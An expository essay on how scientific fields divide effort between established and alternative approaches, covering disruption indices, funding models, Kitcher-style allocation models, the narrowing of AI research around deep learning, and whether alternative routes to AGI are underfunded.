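F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite its references but not the paper. If F is 8, B is 2 and R is 10, then D is 6 ÷ 20, or 0.3. The index runs from −1 for pure development to 1 for pure disruption.

Wu and colleagues found that single authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work. Some of the difference in disruption arises because large and small teams study different topics, but about two thirds remained when the study compared the same scientists in teams of different sizes and controlled for topic. The pattern was less reliable in computer science and engineering,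 where researchers often publish at conferences, but the data covered only journals.

They also found that among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from major government agencies, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large ones. This may be because reviewers prefer safe proposals, or because teams feel bound to carry out the plans they promised. In either case, giving more grants to small teams would not be enough to get more original work.

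In October 2026, Huang and Xie argued in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that the main finding is largely an artefact of the index. Large teams cite more references. The longer a paper's reference list, the more likely it is that a later paper citing it also cites something on the list, which moves a citation from F to B and lowers D. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their lists were as short as those of single authors, the larger teams came out as more disruptive.

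They also proposed a new index, which calculates D against one reference at a time and averages the results. It distinguishes Nobel Prize-winning papers from ordinary ones better than the old index does, and it rises with team size.

Lin, Yang and Wu replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026). Wu was the first author of the original study. Their main example is a 1995 paper that produced a Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of matter, from sodium atoms soon after another group had done it with rubidium. The old index gives this paper −0.55, which fits its role as a development of the earlier result, while the new one gives it +0.61. The difference comes from obscure references, because a reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper can never produce a negative score, and most references in a famous paper are obscure. The new index therefore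 partly measures fame, which helps explain why it identifies Nobel Prize winners so well. This could also explain why large teams score well, since their papers get more citations.

Lin and colleagues then compared papers with the same number of references. Teams, especially those of ten or more, were still more likely than single authors to produce strongly developing work. This is a better test than deleting references at random, but it supports only half of the original claim, because large teams may well do more development without small teams doing more disruption. The two groups of researchers also disagree about whether the old index falls as reference lists get longer, which should be easy to check.

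The dispute also affects Chu and Evans's disruption figures, because reference lists grew longer over the same decades that the fields grew. It doesn't affect their findings about unequal citations and stable lists of most-cited papers.

### When a star dies

A field may also explore less because of who leads it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. Such deaths usually have nothing to do with the state of the research, so they come close to an experiment in removing a field's leader. The study identified 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists had survived.

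After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have. Everyone else published 8.6% more, and the number of government grants supporting their papers rose by about 12%. Within five years, this increase had offset the collaborators' decline. Most of these outsiders came from other fields rather than from rival groups within the subfield. They drew on different literature, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

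Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that living stars kept outsiders away by controlling grants or journals. Outsiders mostly seemed reluctant to challenge them. After a star died, collaborators could still discourage entry, particularly if they influenced funding or publication. A field's size is therefore a poor guide to its openness, since a star's death can change who works in the field without changing its size much.

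They warn against applying their results to sciences with a different structure. Most biomedical researchers work in small, fairly independent groups, whereas particle physics depends on a few enormous machines. Frontier AI is closer to particle physics in this respect.

### Paying people to take risks

Funders can also encourage exploration through the terms of their funding. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI, an American charity, supports scientists for years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. The NIH grants were shorter and tied to specific projects. To make the comparison fairer, the study gave more weight to NIH scientists whose earlier careers resembled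 those of the HHMI investigators.

HHMI support raised the number of papers a scientist published by an estimated 39%, and the number in the top 1% for citations by 96%. The investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before their appointment, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

However, HHMI chooses its investigators very carefully and may notice promise that a publication record does not show. The blog Nintil calls the effect perhaps too good to be true and doubts that the model would work beyond a narrow elite. The study is decent evidence that patient funding helps outstanding scientists explore, but it is little help in predicting what would happen if a government gave every researcher the same freedom.

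### How should 100 researchers divide themselves?

A field may explore too little if everyone follows the best available evidence. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who could use either of two methods to look for a molecule's structure. They all agree that one is more promising, so they all use it and never find the structure. Each chose sensibly, but the community would have done better to keep a few people on the other method. Kitcher's real example is continental drift, which a few geologists kept working on even though geophysicists of the 1920s and 1930s seemed to have shown that continents could not move. The geologists turned out to be right.

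Suppose that 100 researchers can choose between two independent approaches. With *n* people working on it, each approach has this chance of success:

- better approach: 0.6 × (1 − e^(−n/20))
- weaker approach: 0.3 × (1 − e^(−n/20))

The first few people raise the chance a lot, and later ones add less and less. If all 100 join the better approach, the chance of success is 0.60. If 60 join it and 40 join the weaker one, the chances are 0.57 and 0.26, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

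1 − (1 − 0.57) × (1 − 0.26) ≈ 0.68.

Even a million people on the better approach could not match that, because its chance never exceeds 0.60. But in a field with fewer than about 25 researchers, everybody should work on the better approach, because an extra person still helps more there than on the weaker one. In this model, a field has more reason to explore alternatives as it grows.

No planner is needed to bring about a good division. Suppose that the people on a successful approach share the credit for it equally, and that everyone goes where the expected share is largest. The better approach soon gets crowded, so some people prefer a larger share of a less likely success. They stop moving when

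0.6 × (1 − e^(−n/20)) ÷ n = 0.3 × (1 − e^(−(100−n)/20)) ÷ (100 − n),

which happens at about 72 on the better approach and 28 on the weaker one. The chance that at least one succeeds is again about 0.68, only slightly below the best possible. If there is a single prize, which the two groups split when both succeed, about 80 people join the better approach and the chance is 0.67. Kitcher had asked whether people with baser motives might do more for science than high-minded ones. *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), a set of lecture slides, summarizes his answer as a qualified yes for scientists who seek fame.

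### Why people crowd together anyway

In the model, the credit seekers divide themselves well because they know the accurate odds and can move freely. Real researchers have to learn which approach is better, partly from each other. Zollman (2007) simulated a community of scientists and found that it could be more reliable when its members knew less about each other's results, though it then took longer to reach the right answer.

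Suppose that an established method works 50% of the time and a new one works 55% of the time, but nobody knows this yet. If one laboratory tries the new method ten times, there is a 26% chance that it will succeed fewer than five times and look worse than the old one. If everyone reads that result and abandons the new method, the field loses the better option. If three laboratories each try it ten times before hearing from the others, the chance that all three see fewer than five successes is only about 2%. This requires 20 more trials and a longer wait.

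In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009), Zollman found that either stubbornness or limited communication can protect a good idea, but that scientists never agree when both are present. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, also warn that variety does harm when it delays agreement on a theory that works. Keeping results secret is a poor way to preserve variety, since *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) reports that the benefit of less communication disappears under many other settings of the model. It seems safer to let researchers share results freely and pay a few of them to keep pursuing an idea after setbacks.

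Markets can also discourage work on products that people don't want yet. Acemoglu (2011), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, considers an inventor who can improve either a product that people buy now or one they may want later, such as an electric car. Improving the current product earns money at once. By the time anyone wants the other product, somebody else will probably have built on the inventor's work and taken the profit. Few inventors therefore do this early work, even though it benefits society.

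Acemoglu's equations can be used to estimate roughly how large the gap could be. Suppose the future product has an even chance of replacing the current one, a rival has a 90% chance of improving on any invention before then, and each improvement raises quality by 20%. If the chance of success rises with the square root of the time spent, an inventor who wants only profit will spend 0.2% of her time on the future product, while 12% would be best for society. Acemoglu thinks researchers with unusual tastes or beliefs could partly remedy this, because they will work on the future product even if it pays badly.

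In *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"*, Kortum (2012) doubts that fear of rivals holds alternatives back. He thinks good electric cars were slow to arrive because too few people worked on batteries. A larger group would have learned from each other, and their progress would have attracted more people. If he is right, alternatives need enough people to get started more than protection from competitors.

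Costly equipment makes this problem worse, because one person with a new idea can't do much without it. Kitcher also considered approaches that need a critical mass. Suppose that each of the two approaches now needs 40 people to reach its full chance of success, and that with fewer people the chance is only a fraction of this, equal to

3 × (n/40)² − 2 × (n/40)³.

A 60/40 split now gives a 0.72 chance that at least one approach succeeds. But if all 100 researchers start on the better approach, nobody has a reason to leave, because the first to switch would expect less than a tenth of the credit available by staying. In the earlier example, the first to switch would have expected more than twice the credit available by staying.

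Shared funders can stop people from working on different approaches even when equipment is cheap. A funder who ranks the two approaches correctly and supports only the better one will put all 100 people on it, which lowers the chance of success to 0.60. Having ten funders doesn't help if they all ask the same reviewers. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) argues more generally that a good division depends on institutions as well as individual incentives.

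Shared benchmarks have a similar effect. In the model, people are rewarded only for eventual success, but real researchers need jobs and papers in the meantime. If those depend on this year's scores, someone whose approach will take ten years to mature gets neither until then. Voss and Jovanović make this complaint about AI, but other fields have the problem too. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* found that biologists neglect highly promising human genes that they already have the technology to study. Its possible explanations include the career prospects of young researchers, the pattern of grants, and how much people already know about the popular genes.

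If an approach needs a critical mass of researchers, a funder may only have to pay for the first group to switch. In the example with costly equipment, about 20 people would have to switch together before they could expect as much credit as those who stayed. Several more would then join for the credit alone.

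## Has AI research narrowed, and who steers it?

AI research has concentrated on deep learning since about 2012, but it is less clear whether the field covers fewer topics than before. Benchmarks, computer chips and companies have all pushed researchers towards deep learning, and American government programs have been too small to do much to offset this. The concentration helped the field move quickly, but other approaches now make up a much smaller share of research.

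### Measuring the diversity of a field

The best-known attempt to measure narrowing is *A narrowing of AI research?*, first released in 2020. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) collected all 1.84 million papers posted on arXiv up to August 2020 and identified the AI papers by their categories and vocabulary. A program then grouped words that tend to occur together into topics and described each paper as a mixture of topics, such as recommender systems or automated reasoning. After dropping generic academic phrases, the researchers had 557 topics.

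They measured thematic diversity in three ways. Balance is highest when papers spread evenly over the topics. The Rao-Stirling index also takes account of how different the topics are, judging by how rarely they appear in the same paper. In a simple form it is

diversity = the sum, over all pairs of topics, of (share of one × share of the other × distance between them).

If half of a field's papers are about recognizing faces, half are about recognizing other objects, and the distance between the two topics is 0.2, the index is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.05. If the second half were about proving theorems, at a distance of 0.9 from recognizing faces, the index would be 0.225. If a tenth of the papers were about theorems and the rest about faces, it would be 0.081. The Weitzman measure adds up distances but ignores shares, so a topic counts in full even if hardly anybody works on it.

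Balance and the Rao-Stirling index rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. Most versions of the Weitzman measure levelled off earlier. Klinger and his co-authors therefore found that AI research had stopped broadening, even as it grew so fast that 60% of the AI papers in their collection appeared after 2018. They did not find that it covered less ground in 2020 than in 2012. When they repeated the analysis with other methods, diversity sometimes declined slightly after the peak.

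Papers with at least one author from a company were less diverse than the rest on every measure. Companies favoured language, vision, advertising and the computing systems that deep learning needs. Academics did more work on medical imaging, health care, ethics and law, and on methods outside deep learning.

It is less certain that being a company makes an organization's research narrower. Klinger and colleagues also compared 188 organizations, adjusting for how many papers each published. Companies usually came out narrower, but only 5 of the 18 estimates of the difference were clearly different from zero. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Google and Microsoft were among the narrowest organizations. The estimates for individual organizations are also imprecise, but they suggest that leading universities and companies were working on much the same things.

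### What newer data show

*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) covers 494,311 papers from AI conferences and journals between 1990 and 2021. Topics became more equal in size until about 2012, then less equal as deep learning spread. This supports the idea that AI research has narrowed, but it conflicts with the arXiv study, which found that diversity was still rising from 2012 to 2017. One possible reason is that arXiv was attracting new kinds of AI researchers in those years, while the conferences and journals already had an established community.

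In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), Bekkerman, Li and colleagues used the full texts of papers from 2015 to 2025 to measure how much vocabulary differed between pairs of papers. The average difference hardly changed in mathematics and physics, but in computer science it fell almost in a straight line over the decade, slowing slightly after 2021. They attribute the fall to researchers gathering around deep learning and generative AI.

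However, the average would fall even if AI research stayed equally varied but made up a growing share of computer science. Computer science papers have also become more alike in format. The share with the same five standard sections in the same order rose from 25% to 55%. In the health and life sciences, standard phrases about licences and authors' roles explained much of an apparent loss of diversity, but Bekkerman and colleagues removed such phrases only from papers in those two fields, not from computer science papers.

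Language models have quickly taken a large share of AI research. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted papers at five leading conferences. Fewer than 340 a year had a keyword containing "language model" up to 2022, but 3,720 did in 2025, or 19% of the total. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) gives a similar share, around 20%, at the main machine learning conferences by 2024. But the five conferences also grew so much that the number of papers without a "language model" keyword nearly doubled between 2022 and 2025, from about 8,400 to 16,100. Most other topics therefore lost share even though their number of papers didn't fall. Some did shrink in absolute terms. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) found that several older machine learning topics, including classical methods of inference, did so between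 2019 and 2024.

Du, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Paper Espresso*, conclude that AI research is "broadening, not converging". They had a language model label 13,388 papers that were popular on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, between May 2023 and April 2026. In a typical month, the labels were about as varied as if 240 topics had been equally common, and this variety did not decline. However, the sample covers only 2–3% of arXiv, and the monthly number of papers had more than tripled by its peak. Larger samples tend to include more rare topics, so this growth could have hidden some narrowing. Five topics, all closely tied to deep learning, accounted for 56% of the papers.

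Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a topic. A paper about tumours and a paper about traffic have different themes even if both train the same kind of network, so a field can lose approaches while still covering the same themes. This is roughly what happened in AI. Koch and Peterson, two sociologists, counted papers on five approaches at 14 conferences from 1993 to 2018. Publications on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while work on the other approaches stayed flat even as the field grew.

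### How test scores became the measure of progress

For its first thirty years, AI had no agreed way to tell which approach was working best. In the 1980s, some DARPA managers still lacked the expertise to judge the research they funded. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history based on archives and 45 interviews, describes how these managers watched research presentations to see whether the speaker seemed nervous and how the audience reacted.

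In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed awarding a grant through a contest. Teams would transcribe recordings that were new to their programs, the most accurate would win the grant, and all of them would have to share their methods. His colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987, with two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University's program used hand-written rules, while the company BBN used a statistical model that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly, then won decisively against a larger field the next year. Similar contests spread to translation, vision and other problems, and good benchmark scores eventually became almost required to publish at the main conferences.

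Benchmarks did not narrow the field at first. Through the 1990s and 2000s, several statistical methods had similar accuracy, and each was popular for a time. Reviewers also cared about qualities other than accuracy. Many papers included a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, so readers could see which programs learned well from little data. Later papers mostly replaced the graph with a table of final scores, where such a program stands out only if it is also the most accurate.

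After 2012, larger networks trained on more data kept getting better scores, so the safest way to publish was to take the best existing network and improve it a little. Koch and Peterson's later version of the history, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, adds that benchmarks and deep learning reinforced each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which favored deep learning, and large networks were so hard to understand that reviewers had little besides the score to judge them by. Benchmarks alone can't explain the concentration on deep learning, because they had coexisted with a variety of methods for 25 years before one method began to improve reliably as researchers spent more money on it.

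Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for one of the main machine learning conferences, worry about ideas whose value becomes clear only later, often for a different purpose. A new approach has to compete with an old one that has had years of tuning, shared software and suitable hardware. For example, researchers had built neural translation programs by 1997, but statistical ones performed better until the mid-2010s. The LSTM, also published in 1997, received little attention for a decade but later powered voice assistants.

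These examples are weaker evidence than they look. Neural translation was worse on the computers of 1997, and the benchmarks measured that correctly, though it would have been a mistake to treat the scores as a forecast. The ideas in these examples also all survived, so we can't tell from them how many others were lost. Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe lost ideas, but compare the problem to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will prove essential. They would keep benchmarks and add other ways to succeed. A conference could rank papers separately for novelty and performance and accept the best of each, or choose at random among papers of nearly equal quality.

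They worry most about goals that nobody yet knows how to measure, such as making AI safe or understandable. A translation is easy to compare with a good human one, but people disagree about what a safe system is. A popular safety benchmark could therefore lead researchers to optimize the wrong thing.

### Ideas that suit the available chips

In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker described a "hardware lottery", in which an idea succeeds because it suits the computers and software that happen to exist. Klinger and colleagues summarize her argument as saying that deep learning is an example, because its main ideas came decades before suitable machines and data.

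The machines were graphics chips. Drawing a picture requires the same simple calculation for many points at once, and so does running a neural network, where each layer multiplies a long list of numbers by a large table of weights. In 2007 Andrew Ng and his students showed that these chips made training much faster. A program that reasons by rules gains much less, because each step may depend on the result of the one before, which leaves most of the chip idle.

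An unusual network design can use existing chips far less efficiently than a standard one. If a standard network uses 40% of a chip's capacity and an unusual one uses only 4%, the unusual one has to reach the same result with a tenth of the operations to cost the same to run. The standard design's success then widens the gap, because chipmakers design their next products for existing customers, and programmers write software for the most widely used methods.

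The lottery metaphor exaggerates the role of luck, however. Governments and companies have also built hardware for other approaches. Japan's Fifth Generation project made parallel machines for logic, and American companies sold LISP machines, but symbolic AI still ran into trouble. Deep learning needed suitable chips to succeed, but they would not have made a method work if it couldn't learn. Hooker's argument is most useful as a warning about failed experiments. If an idea does badly on a graphics chip, the idea may be poor or the chip may be wrong for it, and few researchers can afford to design another chip to find out.

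### What companies control

Companies produced 91.6% of notable AI models in 2025, a share that has grown steadily over the past decade. Google has produced 191 since 2014, compared with 26 each for Stanford and Tsinghua University in Beijing, the most productive universities. Developers also release their training code less often. According to Stanford HAI, they withheld it for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, whereas in 2020 they released it about as often as they withheld it. Outsiders can use many of these models, but they can't easily rerun the training to test a different idea.

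These figures reflect who can pay for large models more than who has ideas. University researchers still write most AI papers. But Koch and Peterson report that companies and the leading universities create most of the benchmarks that everyone else uses, so they influence research they don't pay for. A senior scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation was the path of least resistance, because it guaranteed some improvement, while an intellectual breakthrough was unpredictable. A manager who has to justify next year's budget would probably also choose the guaranteed improvement.

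Companies also hire many of the people who might explore something else. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites an estimate that 70% of new AI doctorates go straight into industry. *Attention and Money Is All You Need* used American census records to follow 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. It found that the top 1% of company scientists who publish now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. It also found that researchers who moved permanently from a university to a company wrote 65% fewer papers a year and obtained about six times as many patents.

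Academics who move to companies may also publish less original work. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025) finds that young, highly cited academics from leading institutions are the most likely to leave, and that the novelty and impact of their research tend to fall afterwards. The study covers 143,000 researchers from 2000 to 2021, according to the survey *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026). But citation-based measures of originality are disputed, and companies may keep their most original results secret. These researchers' publications can therefore show that they contribute less to open science, but are poor evidence that they have fewer new ideas.

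Researchers who stay in academia have few chips. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics chips at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting computers. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) cites another survey in which only 10% of scientists had state-of-the-art hardware. Training a language model with 100 billion parameters would take nearly 50 years even on four fast chips.

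A shortage of chips makes universities more adventurous to some extent, since it gives them a reason to look for methods that need fewer. Allen and Taufer note that academics have often developed ideas on small machines that others later scaled up. But *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that papers with more computing power behind them tended to receive more citations. The study reviewed 6,517 papers on large general-purpose models and surveyed 229 of their first authors. The pattern may be because large experiments are more useful to other researchers, or because well-equipped groups also have famous members. Either way, a young academic who wants citations has a reason to join a group with chips.

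### What governments pay for

Governments could support the approaches that companies neglect, but they now spend much less on AI research than companies do. In 2021 the US government spent $1.5 billion on academic AI research outside defence, about as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Grants also became harder to win from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research in computing. In the 2025 fiscal year, the NSF's total funding held steady, but it made about 20% fewer new grants and approved 19% of applications, down from 26%. Allen and Taufer think more of the money is going to fewer, larger projects, though the agency could have produced the same figures by starting to pay several years of each grant at once. Either way, an applicant with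 an unusual idea is less likely to be funded, and reviewers who must reject four out of five proposals may well become more cautious.

Research spending is also becoming more unequal across university computing departments. In an annual survey of American departments that award doctorates, spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in one year, while spending at the 25th percentile hardly changed. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, a program to use AI in science, offered $293 million in March 2026 and gave applicants about six weeks for the first phase, so only groups that already had partners and grant-writing staff could easily respond.

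The most direct remedy is to lend academics computers. The National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing and data, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for a center to run a permanent version. Meta reportedly offered a single researcher $250 million over four years, or $62.5 million a year, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026). The comparison is a little unfair, because the center will organize access to machines that other budgets pay for. Even so, public computing on this scale is too small for universities to compete with frontier labs. It is probably better used to let many small groups test ideas that need a few dozen chips.

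Countries differ in what they study, which preserves some variety. Between 1990 and 2021, the United States specialized in topics including language and robotics, China in computer vision and older statistical methods, and Japan in robots and manufacturing. But Zhou and colleagues found that countries mostly moved into topics close to their existing strengths. A government that wants an entirely new approach may therefore have to pay to develop related skills first.

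China's public sector backs at least one prominent alternative to large language models. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020, is led by Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision researcher who spent much of his career in the United States. He wants systems that learn from little data and act on their own goals and values, and his institute has built a simulated child called Tong Tong to develop such systems. But one institute is weak evidence about how China divides its research money. Chinese companies have mostly taken the same approach as American ones, and Alibaba alone released 11 notable models in 2025.

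### The case for concentration

The strongest evidence for benchmarks is how badly AI researchers settled disputes without them. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky disagreed for decades about whether machines should reason by formal logic, and neither could produce a result that the other had to accept. The speech contests of 1987 and 1988 largely settled a similar argument in two years. They also rescued a method that was unfashionable because experts at the time preferred rules. A fair test can protect newcomers from established opinion, at least while they can afford to take part.

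Common tests also let results accumulate. The statistician David Donoho calls the combination of shared data, shared code and open contests "frictionless reproducibility". A student can download last month's best program, change one part and find out within days whether the change helped. Without this, groups spend much of their time rebuilding each other's work or arguing about whose test was fairer. Koch and Peterson dislike the outcome, but they accept that it challenges the belief that science advances best when researchers choose their own problems. They even suggest that the concentration on commercial tasks was bringing AI closer to its founders' dream of general intelligence. The progress of language models since then has strengthened that argument.

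Deep learning also has room for considerable variety. Diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step, barely existed as a research topic before 2021 but appeared in about 2,100 papers at the five leading conferences in 2025. Specialties share tools, so ideas spread quickly between them. The transformer now processes images as well as text, and AlphaGo combined neural networks with an older method of searching through possible moves.

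But researchers within deep learning crowd together too. Du and colleagues found that by early 2025, about 65% of the popular papers on reinforcement learning mentioned the same new training method, and that the typical topic lost half its share within a month of its peak. Variety within one approach also gives no protection against a weakness that all its versions share. If general intelligence requires learning continuously from a few examples, and large networks turn out to be unable to do that, building many different large networks won't help.

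## Are other routes to AGI underfunded?

Some other routes to AGI are probably underfunded, but not the best-known ones, whose founders have recently raised billions of dollars. Cheap experiments by unknown researchers are more likely to be underfunded. A small budget isn't enough to show this, though, because an idea that can't work should get no money at all.

### When is a route underfunded?

Scaling means improving a model by training it with more compute, data and parameters. Another route to AGI is underfunded if the next dollar spent on it would raise the chance or value of success by more than the next dollar spent on scaling would.

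Suppose that scaling has a 70% chance of leading to AGI, and that another $10 billion would raise this to 70.1%. Suppose also that the same sum would raise another route's chance from 1% to 2%. If the two routes are independent and lead to equally good systems, the other route makes a difference only in the 30% of cases where scaling fails, so its extra percentage point adds 0.3 points to the overall chance of AGI. Scaling would add only 0.1 points, so the other route is underfunded. But if the money raised the other route's chance by only 0.2 points, it would add just 0.06 points overall, and scaling would be the better use of the money. Neither conclusion depends on how much each route receives today.

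Whether another route is underfunded also depends on how valuable its success would be. If it led to an AGI that was far cheaper to run, that AGI would be worth having even after scaling had succeeded.

Nobody knows the real percentages, so people must rely on indirect signs. One sign of underfunding would be capable researchers who have a testable idea but no money to test it. If an area were overfunded, new money would mostly raise the pay of people who would have done the work anyway. The size of the whole field also matters. In the earlier example of two approaches, putting people on the weaker one made sense only once there were about 25 researchers.

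### What the 2025 survey asked

People who think other routes deserve more money often cite a survey in a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society (AAAI, 2025). In the survey, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the shortcomings that the report's 24 expert panelists saw in the systems of the time, including poor long-term planning, an inability to keep learning and no lasting memory of particular events.

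The survey had 475 respondents. About two thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered the ones on AI with a physical body, so the 76% may describe far fewer than 475 people. Academics can rarely afford to train a large model, so they have less experience of what scaling can do and more reason to hope that another approach will work.

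The phrase "current AI approaches" is also vague. If a company reaches AGI by adding one important new method to a language model, both the company and the sceptics could claim to have been right. A respondent who doubts that scaling will produce AGI could also consider every alternative even less likely to succeed, and on that view moving money to the alternatives would be a mistake.

Respondents came closer to recommending an alternative when asked about symbolic methods. Of those who gave an estimate, 61.8% thought symbolic methods would have to make up at least half of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning, and a quarter put the share at three quarters or more. AAAI published these answers in March 2025, before nearly all the mathematical results of 2026.

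### What might be missing

Each of the main alternatives starts from something that people do well and language models do badly.

**World models.** A world model predicts how an action will change the surroundings, so a system can test a plan before acting. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that scaling language models will not be enough to reach human-level AI. His design, called JEPA, compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts that summary instead of every word or pixel, which lets it ignore unimportant details. According to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved objects it had not seen before on command.

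**Data-efficient learning.** This research aims to build models that learn as much as today's do from far fewer examples. The start-up Flapping Airplanes estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. For text, the lower figure is about right. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 150 million by age 20, while a model trained on 10 trillion words gets nearly 70,000 times as many. However, people also learn by seeing and touching things, and the model ends up knowing many more facts.

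**Continual learning.** A model whose parameters are frozen can't learn a job by doing it, the way a new employee does. A continual learner would keep adjusting its parameters as it worked. This is hard partly because training a network on new material can make it worse at what it learned before.

**Neurosymbolic methods** combine neural networks with explicit rules. In Brodsky's *Beyond big models*, Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI study, gives the example of a language model that drafts an answer and a symbolic program that checks whether it makes logical sense. This check catches some of the model's bad answers.

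### Sutskever's "age of research"

Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024, has offered an explanation for why companies might neglect such ideas. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Like the Apple scientist whom Koch and Peterson interviewed, he thinks companies chose scaling because it was the low-risk investment. A company could therefore prefer scaling even when research had the higher expected value.

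Sutskever thinks the field has returned to an age of research, "just with big computers". His main reason is that models generalize much worse than people. He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and will probably have the better career. He argues that evolution may explain why people learn to see and move so easily, but not why they learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have shaped. He infers that people have a better way of learning.

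His argument for new research is not quite an argument for more money. He says there are now "more companies than ideas by quite a bit", which suggests that ideas are the scarce input. He also points out that good ideas have needed little compute. AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 photograph contest, used two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. If that is still true, a new route might need only a small budget at first.

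Patel objected that the transformer became standard only because people tested it with more and more compute, and asked how SSI would know which of 50 ideas was the next transformer. Sutskever answered that SSI had enough compute to convince itself and others, because larger companies spend much of theirs on serving customers and divide the rest among many projects. Sutskever may be right, but Gundlach and colleagues' experiments support Patel, since the transformer's advantage was much smaller at small scale. Proving an idea may cost far more than having it, so a new route could have plenty of money in its early years and run short just as it became promising.

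Two days after The Decoder reported on the interview, Sutskever clarified that scaling would keep improving models without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing (update to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*, 2025). He will not say publicly what he thinks is missing.

### The Bitter Lesson

The classic case for scaling is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that general methods that use more computation have beaten all others over 70 years of AI research. He describes a recurring pattern in which researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a simpler method that relies on massive search or learning eventually overtakes their program.

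Sutton's first example is chess. Most researchers in computer chess had tried to capture how people understand the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching through huge numbers of moves. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. He also cites the success of statistical methods in speech recognition. Sutton blames the researchers' short time horizon. Available compute hardly changes during a single project, so adding human knowledge is the obvious way to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period, compute becomes so much cheaper that the added knowledge gets in the way.

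The general method won in all of Sutton's examples, and a fair test would also include general methods that failed. Still, the pattern is strong enough to worry anyone who wants to write human knowledge into a machine. Cyc, with its 25 million hand-entered statements, fits the pattern. The argument applies more strongly to neurosymbolic methods than to the other routes, though a program that only checks logic contains very little human knowledge about any particular problem.

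The essay is a much weaker argument against the other alternatives. World models, continual learning and data-efficient learning are all forms of learning that might improve with more compute. It is not clear that the essay even supports language models, since they learn mostly from text that people wrote, and Sutton wants machines that make discoveries for themselves. In *Richard Sutton*, another interview by Patel, he argued that current architectures generalize poorly to situations unlike those they were trained on. So one can accept the bitter lesson and still want to spend less on language models.

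### What large models had done by late 2026

In January 2026, Mint reported that many leading AI researchers thought models like ChatGPT and Claude had effectively reached a dead end and would never match human intelligence. Developments over the next eleven months counted against the claim that these models had reached a dead end.

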